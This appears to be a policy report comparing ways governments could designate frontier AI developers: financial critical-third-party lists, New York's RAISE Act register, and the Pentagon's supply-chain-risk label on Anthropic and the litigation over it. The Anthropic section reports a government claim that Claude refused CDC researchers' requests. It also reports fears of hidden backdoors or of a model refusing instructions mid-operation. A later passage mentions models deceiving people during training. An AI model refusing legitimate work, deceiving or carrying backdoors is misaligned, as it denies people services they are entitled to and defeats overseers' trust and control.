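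On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The law does not cap the number, but the government expects it to stay small.

The Treasury names a company, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. Although BlackRock is best known as an investment manager, the regulators are interested in Aladdin, the software it supplies to other institutions for managing their investments. The Treasury tells each company by letter which of its services are material, and the regulators can later revise that selection without a new designation. An AI authority could likewise put Larkfield on a public list and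 specify the covered models by letter, updating the letter whenever Larkfield built a new model.

Five corporate groups are now on both lists: Amazon, Bloomberg, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The British regulators and the ESAs prepared for this overlap in January 2026, before the Treasury had designated any suppliers, by signing a memorandum on sharing information and coordinating inspections. Most of the memorandum's provisions apply only to suppliers that both sides have designated, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*.

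### AI developers and the two lists

Neither regime has designated a company for developing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build models, but the regulators designated their cloud businesses because financial firms run their systems on those services. A model that a bank uses through Google Cloud could come under oversight as part of the cloud service, but Google's work on its next model would not.

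In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers critical to finance. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that the committee wanted this done before the end of the year. The committee welcomed the Treasury's designation of the four cloud providers in July, but added that the government may need to consider specific AI firms as financial companies use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

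By early December the Treasury had acted on the part of that recommendation about cloud providers, but it did not appear to have proposed designating an AI developer. It announces designations only after deciding on them, so it could be considering one privately.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in July that critical third parties "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" as financial institutions come to depend on them, according to the regulators' joint statement (EIN Presswire, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). She did not single out AI, but her argument would cover an AI developer if enough banks depended on it.

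On 31 July 2026, the ESAs issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks from frontier AI under DORA. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement is addressed to those firms and puts no new legal duties on model suppliers. The statement will still affect developers through their contracts, because DORA requires financial firms to demand terms on incident reporting, audits, termination and subcontracting. If a model supports a critical function, the supplier may also have to take part in security tests that imitate real attackers. The ESAs can therefore influence a developer through its customers without putting it on any list.

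A developer could still qualify for designation under the existing criteria. Suppose 600 European banks use an assistant from a developer called Larkfield to summarise meetings. The banks' registers would list the contracts, but an outage would be a nuisance and the ESAs would have little reason to investigate further. If 200 of those banks let a Larkfield model decide which card payments to block as fraud, an outage could interrupt payments, and Larkfield would become a serious candidate.

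Larkfield's best argument would be that it is easy to replace, since a bank can switch to another developer's model more easily than it can move its records to another cloud provider. This is somewhat persuasive, but the bank would have to test the new model thoroughly before using it for payments.

Many banks might also use the model through a cloud provider, which would make Larkfield a subcontractor. DORA's criteria count indirect reliance, so the ESAs could still designate Larkfield, but they could reasonably conclude that overseeing the cloud provider was enough.

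### Oversight of resilience, not of development

In the EU, the Lead Overseer examines how a designated supplier governs itself and manages the risks to its services. It can demand documents, inspect premises and impose penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate. Its recommendations are not binding, and a supplier can instead explain why it will not follow them. If the risk remains, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

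British regulators can write and enforce rules for designated suppliers. These suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Under both the British and EU regimes, financial firms remain responsible for the risks of relying on suppliers. The ECB plans to check whether banks could keep critical functions running if a supplier failed.

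These powers would let regulators ask Larkfield whether its payment model has a backup, how quickly it could recover from a cyberattack, and whom it would call first. They would not let regulators judge whether its next model could help someone build a weapon, or order Larkfield to stop training that model. Larkfield could therefore satisfy every resilience rule and still do work that triggers a pause.

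The aims of the two kinds of rule could conflict. If a triggered pause stopped only new training, the banks would be unaffected, because Larkfield's current model would keep running. If it also required Larkfield to withdraw a model already in use, it would cause the sort of outage that financial regulators designate suppliers to prevent, and those regulators would have good reason to ask for an exemption. Lawmakers would need to decide in advance whether a pause covers models in use and, if so, how long banks have to switch.

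## How US authorities identify AI developers by law, register and label

No US federal agency supervises AI developers as a group, although bills in Congress would let an agency name them. California, New York and Illinois define them by statute, and New York also keeps a register. The White House collected signatures from six companies. The Pentagon labelled one company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk.

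### The definitions in state law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act's final version in March 2026, after an amendment gave it the same training compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

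The RAISE Act's text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, builds on three definitions:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

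The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as it does under the European Commission's guidelines, but the threshold is ten times the EU's. Larkfield, the invented developer, had to notify the Commission about its model Alder, which used 3×10²⁵ FLOP, but Alder would not make Larkfield a frontier developer in New York.

New York requires all frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model they release and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months they must send New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's rules therefore cover models that a developer never sells, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

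The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, and it adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers (2026).

Changing the thresholds takes a new law. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, but it cannot change the thresholds under the Act. From 2028, its yearly report must include any updates it recommends. California's Department of Technology makes similar recommendations to the legislature. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, so it should be able to respond faster when the number becomes outdated.

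### New York's register

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers, runs the portal through its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

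A company registers by filing a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. It also pays a share of the state's cost of administering the Act.

DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, leaving out their contacts, but the Act sets no date for the first list. The Act does not require a company to state its training compute or revenue when it files, although DIGIT may ask for more information. A competitor could see from the list that Larkfield had registered but could not check why.

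A company that fails to register faces a fine of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid fees. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company on the register. The state's attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to submit a required document, presumably including the disclosure statement, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Infobae reports that a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against companies that do not register. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement a week after the portal opened.

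The daily fines provision also has a drafting flaw. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A court would probably read this as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a company facing a fine would object that the term is undefined.

The state may not notice when a company fails to file. The Act gives DIGIT no express power to demand training records from such a company. Registered companies have a small reason to report a competitor that has not filed, since its absence raises their share of the costs.

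### Contesting a status that nobody decided

New York never formally decides that a company is a large frontier developer, so there is no decision to challenge. The National Law Review advises companies to write a memorandum recording how they classified their models, counted compute and revenue, and assessed their connection to New York. A company that concludes it is outside the definition does not file, and it can defend that conclusion at the hearing that precedes any daily fine. New York's general administrative law also lets a company ask an agency whether a statute applies to it.

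The company can dispute only the numbers, its connection to New York and whether an exemption applies. It cannot avoid the duties by showing that its models are harmless, as developers can try to do under the EU's AI Act.

Suppose Larkfield, with 2026 revenue of $480 million, trains a successor to Alder using 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. It is a frontier developer and must report incidents, but it does not have to register. If the investor that controls Larkfield has revenue of $30 million, their combined revenue is $510 million and Larkfield must register. Without that investor, Larkfield would not have to register until January 2028, even if its 2027 revenue were $900 million.

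A revenue test suits a triggered pause better than a spending test because a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, so obeying the pause would not quickly take it off the list. But the revenue test has a worse flaw. A company with several billion dollars from investors and no product yet would not have to register, and it could be the rival that a pause is meant to stop.

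Officials have almost no discretion under these laws because numerical thresholds determine who must file. They cannot add a critic of the governor to the register or leave out a friend. They also cannot add Quillon, the invented company whose model Ardent used 2×10²⁵ FLOP, even if Ardent turned out to be better at designing weapons than any model above the threshold.

### Six signatures at the White House

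On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies that month as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

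The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it, and a signatory could ignore it or withdraw without breaking the law. A president needs authority from Congress to impose such duties on private companies.

Falsely claiming to have an external auditor would be riskier for a signatory. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and such a claim could violate it.

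The accord's six signatories make a poor list of frontier developers. Nvidia signed although it is mainly a chip company, while Amazon and Microsoft, which both build models, did not. The accord did not use a published test to decide who should sign, so the names show only which companies the White House chose to invite and which of them agreed. If only signatories had to pause, the developer most determined to continue would not sign.

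### How the Pentagon came to label Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite those limits, the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

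In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its services.

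Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March and took effect immediately. It gave the company 30 days to appeal, but Anthropic did not receive the documents explaining the department's reasons until after it sued on 9 March.

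### Two statutes for one label

Hegseth used two laws, both written to protect government systems from compromised suppliers. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks through a globalised technology industry. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers similar acts by "any person".

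Neither law has numerical thresholds. Under section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The supplier has no right to a hearing beforehand, presumably because Congress had foreign adversaries in mind. FASCSA normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision, except in urgent cases.

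Emil Michael, an under secretary of the department, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's post. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic insisted on its terms, wanted an approval role in operations, and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

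### The arguments on each side

The government's case rests on what might happen if Claude refused an instruction during combat. The Department of War feared that people could die, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government pointed out that Claude had declined to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and that Anthropic had questioned a military use of its technology. The department also argued that it could not trust a supplier that wanted a say over lawful uses.

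Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a deployed model. It has no access to Claude on the department's systems, cannot shut the model down or see what users type, and enforces its terms only by contract. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

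Anthropic mainly argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. The government's conduct helped this argument. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential only days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

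Neither side disputes that the department may stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers. They disagree over whether it could also exclude Anthropic from other companies' contracts. The government has a fair point, since a contractor that builds Claude into a military product could bring the same refusals with it. That would not justify Hegseth's order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

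### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges to designations under the two laws go to different courts. The section 3252 case went to the federal district court in San Francisco, which provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March. The FASCSA case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

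| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final ruling by | District court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |
| Procedural errors | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

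In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing that the Fifth Amendment required. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the department had considered. Anthropic lost only a separate claim about the separation of powers and some claims against particular agencies.

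The D.C. Circuit asked a narrower question, whether Hegseth's judgement under FASCSA was reasonable, and resolved unclear points of the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that how Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company cannot access the model afterwards. The majority also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

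The two courts disagree about why the government acted, although they had largely the same evidence. Their rulings do not directly contradict each other on the law. Steptoe notes that the appeals court did not question Judge Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought FASCSA also requires malice.

### What contractors must do

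The injunction against the section 3252 designation did not remove the label. Michael wrote on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

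Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The department had already asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and had set 30 September as its deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity. A contractor may therefore need to search its own and its subcontractors' software for a model that it is free to use for every other customer.

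On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept when the ruling lets an agency exclude a domestic supplier over its terms of use. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court did not appear to have decided by late November.

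### When the criteria fit every company

The appeals court's reading of FASCSA would cover most frontier developers, because they all train their own models, their models all refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what a model will do. If those facts are enough to make a supplier a risk, it is unclear from the statute why the department chose Anthropic and not its competitors. The government's answer is that Anthropic refused terms that others accepted. That difference is a reason to buy from someone else, but the law was written to deal with sabotage.

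The litigation shows how much is open to dispute when an official can choose among companies that all fit the criteria. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of "risk", whether malice mattered, what the real motive was, and whether skipping the required steps made any difference. A developer that disputed its place on New York's register would have far less to argue about.

Thin criteria would be more dangerous in a triggered pause than in the Pentagon's label. The label hurts the company it names, but officials who drew up a pause list could also help a favoured developer by leaving it off. They would rely on developers to report dangerous findings, and a company that had seen another punished for criticising the government might keep quiet.

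The department did apply the label as quickly as a triggered pause would require. Eight days passed between Hegseth's ultimatum and the letter that put the designation into effect, while the courts took five to seven months to reach their final rulings. But the department could have given its reasons and still moved quickly, and a law can require a hearing after an urgent decision, as the one governing FSOC does.

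## Proposals to name frontier AI developers

In a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for building a frontier AI law around companies, but their sample statute gives nobody the power to name specific companies. The law would cover any company that met a definition, as in California and New York. They do not choose a regulator or describe how a company could contest its status. They call their ideas exploratory and may not agree about which duties the law should impose. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

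### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drug making, because attackers keep finding new ways to subvert an AI system and its developer has to keep watching it. A drug takes years to develop, and once a batch has shipped, the company can do little to make it more dangerous. A bank provides services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. US law therefore regulates drugs one by one, but regulates many financial firms as companies.

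The comparison with banking is weaker when it comes to identifying companies. Supervisors know which banks exist because a bank needs a licence before it opens, but AI developers don't need a licence to train a model.

Regulating the company also covers dangers that arise when a developer's models work together. In one of the paper's examples, a developer's most capable model can act on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, while a much weaker model at the same company has some. A law that listed individual models might include only the first.

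Lawmakers could instead regulate how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives people, would arise during training, when users could not detect or fix them. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs and services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

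### Is computation easier to measure than spending?

Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that anyone setting a training compute threshold has to answer. They ask whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and whether to count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, and a successor that trains below the threshold because a listed model designed a better method. The European Commission has answered some of these questions in its guidelines, but US states could each answer them differently, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another.

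*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the opposite case. It describes compute as "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify" and says that compute correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type. It adds that a high compute threshold spares small developers because training runs that large are very expensive.

The size of a training run was a better guide to a model's ability when pretraining used nearly all the computation. The standard estimate was once about 99%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, but by 2025 industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total, and many expected its share to grow. That shift weakens the link between resources and ability that Caputo describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). I think the best argument for a company test is that a company's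 total spending on computers can still identify the large developers, even if the size of one training run no longer shows how good a model is.

Spending has definitional problems of its own, however, such as the disputed $150 million for chat assistant computers at Larkfield, the invented developer.

### A company near the line

The sample statute counts only spending on models trained on extensive, diverse data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person, or better. A company near the spending threshold could therefore dispute what its models were meant to do as well as how much it spent. If Larkfield had spent $200 million on a model that only forecasts the weather, it could leave that amount out of its total.

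Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention other triggers. Lawmakers could count only spending on compute, accept either of two measures, or require both a large budget and a large model. Suppose Larkfield spent $600 million of its undisputed $950 million on compute, and its largest model is still Alder, at 3×10²⁵ FLOP. The $500 million threshold in the table is invented.

| Trigger | Does it cover Larkfield? |
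|---|---|
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Only if the $150 million counts |
| More than $500 million a year on compute | Yes |
| Either of the above | Yes |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

The either-or version covers Larkfield without anyone having to decide whether running a chat assistant is research. That would help a triggered pause, which needs its list ready in advance, but it would also cover more companies.

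Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly avoid borderline cases by setting the spending threshold high. Start-ups would then be far below it, and the government could use its few technical experts on the companies that matter most. They also expect to change the threshold less often than one based on compute, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do. They seem right about the companies, but spending may change faster. If frontier development keeps getting more expensive, companies well behind the leaders will eventually spend $1 billion too.

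The paper offers a company just over the line no draft decision and no chance to reply before its duties begin.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest in a note that the law could also apply some duties to any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, even if the company falls below the spending threshold. They would draft this trigger cautiously because experts disagree about what would count as evidence. The trigger could cover Quillon, whose model Ardent might be dangerous even though the company spends little, but it would again give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

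If dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models, a second company-based regime might work, provided that only a few firms were building those models. Otherwise, the paper acknowledges a case for strict rules on who may possess and use powerful models, but warns that such rules would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. It more readily recommends investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

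### Who could decide in the United States

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants an enforceable federal framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. These criticisms concern developers' duties, but stricter duties would also give companies more reason to dispute who is covered.

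One option is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Most American stockbrokers belong to one. The executive branch is considering an SRO for AI, according to an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare. The article proposes that the SRO's rules bind all frontier AI developers with the force of law. A developer could appeal against enforcement to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

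That is more protection than the Carnegie paper's sample statute offers. But an appeal against enforcement normally comes after the duties have begun. A company that denies being a frontier developer needs a decision before then, especially if the duty is to stop training.

Critics of the SRO model fear that the industry would capture it. The Lawfare article argues that carefully designing the SRO's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency can reduce this risk. The risk would be particularly serious for membership decisions, since existing members would have a financial interest in how the SRO treated their competitors. If a pause were triggered, they would want it to cover every rival, however small, so the supervising agency would be a better judge of who should be a member.

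Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's request that the US government loosen antitrust rules to let companies cooperate on safety. Gomez said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Cohere competes with those companies, so it too has an interest in the argument.

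The major questions doctrine gives Congress another reason, besides the end of the *Chevron* doctrine, to write the test into law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), discusses this doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. An agency would probably be fairly safe from such a challenge if it named a handful of companies under a test written into the statute, but it would be at more risk if it rewrote the test itself and brought in hundreds of companies.

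Congress may be more receptive to such proposals in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump opposes AI regulation and could veto the new version.

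### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called for an international body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which publishes the yearly list of systemically important banks. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described the most ambitious possible role for the new board. He said in September that it would evaluate AI models before release to check that they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Carney described a more modest minimum at a summit in Shenzhen in November, saying that countries should develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons about responding to incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*.

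Press reports of these remarks do not mention a power to name developers, criteria for choosing them or a way for a company to object. If the board tested models before release, it would need some way to choose developers, because it would have to know who was about to release a model. It could rely on volunteers, but then a developer with something to hide could choose not to take part.

The FSB model also suits pre-release testing less well than it suits a list. FSB (2026) describes the FSB's role as coordinating national authorities, so a similar board for AI would need national AI supervisors to do the testing. The European Commission could do this in the EU, but the United States has no such supervisor, and most of the obvious candidates for designation are American.

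On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called on governments to support the safe and responsible release of frontier AI models as a priority. The FSB is considering what it can do within its financial stability mandate.

Canada's idea has some support. Solomon discussed the board with G7 ministers in September and convened a G20 meeting on AI safety. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said, without endorsing the board, that Europe would work with countries including Canada on evaluating models, early warnings and security. In November three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter asking EU leaders to back the board, Uuk reported. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them.

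The United States is the main obstacle. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. If American regulators did not take part, a board could still name American developers, but only other countries' authorities could attach duties to the list, and mainly for products sold in their own markets.

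On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly", but would not say directly whether the board was confirmed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

### Triggers without a list

In a joint statement at the UN in September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway and South Africa, proposed that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", Karadeglija reported. The last of these functions is close to a trigger for a pause, but a dangerous finding would lead to a meeting of governments, not a halt. The reported text does not specify which developers would have to report their findings or which would have to act after the meeting.

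The Paris call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 declaration, identifies companies by their signatures. Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, signed it. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut down their systems when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord in September, did not sign, nor did the US or Chinese governments. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

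The Paris call needs no rebuttal procedure because a company that objects can decline to sign. But if regulators want a triggered pause, it has the same weakness as the White House accord. It would not bind even the signatories to each other, so OpenAI would not have to stop anything if Anthropic shut down a faulty system.

Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that governments can regulate development at the global frontier in the usual ways, partly because he thinks verification makes enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would put less weight on use and more on developers. His objection about verification applies more to a pause than to the list of developers it would cover. Rivals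 could identify a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI much more easily than they could confirm that it had stopped training.

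## Criteria, rebuttal, speed and exit compared

The EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act (DMA) each take two rows in this table because each has a separate route for designating a model or company that falls below its numerical thresholds.

| Regime | What it names | Main criteria | Who holds the data | Who must prove the case | Rebuttal | Time in the rules | Longest known time | Way off the list |
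|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model | Training compute, as a sign of capability | Developer | Developer | Arguments sent with the notification | 2 weeks to notify; no deadline for a decision | No published case | No written procedure |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Model | Seven criteria without weights | Developer | Commission | General right to be heard | None | No published case | Request after 6 months, with new reasons |
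| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Service | 45 million monthly EU users | Service, which publishes its count | Commission, but gaps in the data count against the service | Dispute over the count or type of service | No deadline to designate; 4 months to comply | 10 months from first figure to designation (ChatGPT) | A full year below the number |
| DMA, above the numbers | Company, for listed services | Turnover or market value, users, three years | Company | Company | Arguments sent with the notification, then perhaps an investigation | 2 months to notify, 45 working days to decide, 6 months to comply | 7 months from notification to decision (iMessage, Bing, Edge) | Review every 3 years or on request |
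| DMA, below the numbers | Company, for listed services | Size, users, lock-in | Company and its customers | Commission | Reply to preliminary findings | Target of 12 months, then 6 to comply | More than 12 months, still open (Amazon and Microsoft clouds) | Same as above |
| UK strategic market status | Company, for one activity | Turnover, then market power | Company | Competition and Markets Authority | Consultation on a proposed decision | 9 months | 9 months (Google search) | Lapses after 5 years |
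| FSOC | Nonbank financial company | Listed factors without numbers | Company and its regulators | FSOC | Hearing before the final vote, then court | Up to 120 days from proposal to decision | 17 months from notice of in-depth review to final vote (MetLife) | Yearly review and a two-thirds vote |
| Global bank list | Banking group | Score of 130 from 13 indicators | Bank; supervisors check | Nobody, since it is arithmetic | Data corrections | Yearly cycle | 2 years from balance sheet to extra capital | Score below 130 |
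| EU technology suppliers (DORA) | Supplier | Dependence of financial firms, ease of replacement | Supplier's customers | European Supervisory Authorities | Statement within 6 weeks | Yearly list | 10 months from start of regime to first list | Yearly assessment |
| UK critical third parties | Supplier | Threat to financial stability or confidence | Regulators and financial firms | Treasury | About 3 months for representations | About 6 months, by policy | 18 months from start of rules to first names | Treasury decision |
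| New York register | Developer that files | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Developer | Developer classifies itself | Hearing before a daily fine | Filing due by 1 January 2027 | No case yet | Lower revenue in the previous year |
| US supply chain risk label | Company | Risk of sabotage or subversion | Defense Department | Department, with deference from courts | Mostly after the decision | None | 8 days from ultimatum to letter (Anthropic) | Withdrawal or a court order |

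### Reach, size and capability

Reach is the number of people who use a product, size is a company's money or assets, and capability is what a model can do. An authority can't measure all three at the same time. It can count users only after a launch, and the DMA's presumption requires three years of large user numbers. New York uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so its figure may be almost a year out of date.

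Training compute is the earliest available measure because developers reserve their computers before training begins. Nobody can measure the model's capability until much later, and competing models improve in the meantime. The AI Act uses compute because it is available early, although it is a cruder measure.

A threshold's legal effect matters as much as what it measures. Microsoft's search engine Bing had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is the user threshold in both the DSA and the DMA. Under the DSA, that made Bing a very large online search engine. Under the DMA, it created only a presumption that Bing should be designated, which Microsoft rebutted. Wolters Kluwer's *22 Core Platform Services for 6 Gatekeepers* called this contrast "quite atypical" when the Commission opened its investigation, but it follows from the laws' different targets. The DSA targets services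 with large audiences, while the DMA targets services that businesses depend on to reach customers. Lawmakers who borrow a threshold from another regime should not expect it to pick out the same companies.

### Rebuttal before and after the decision

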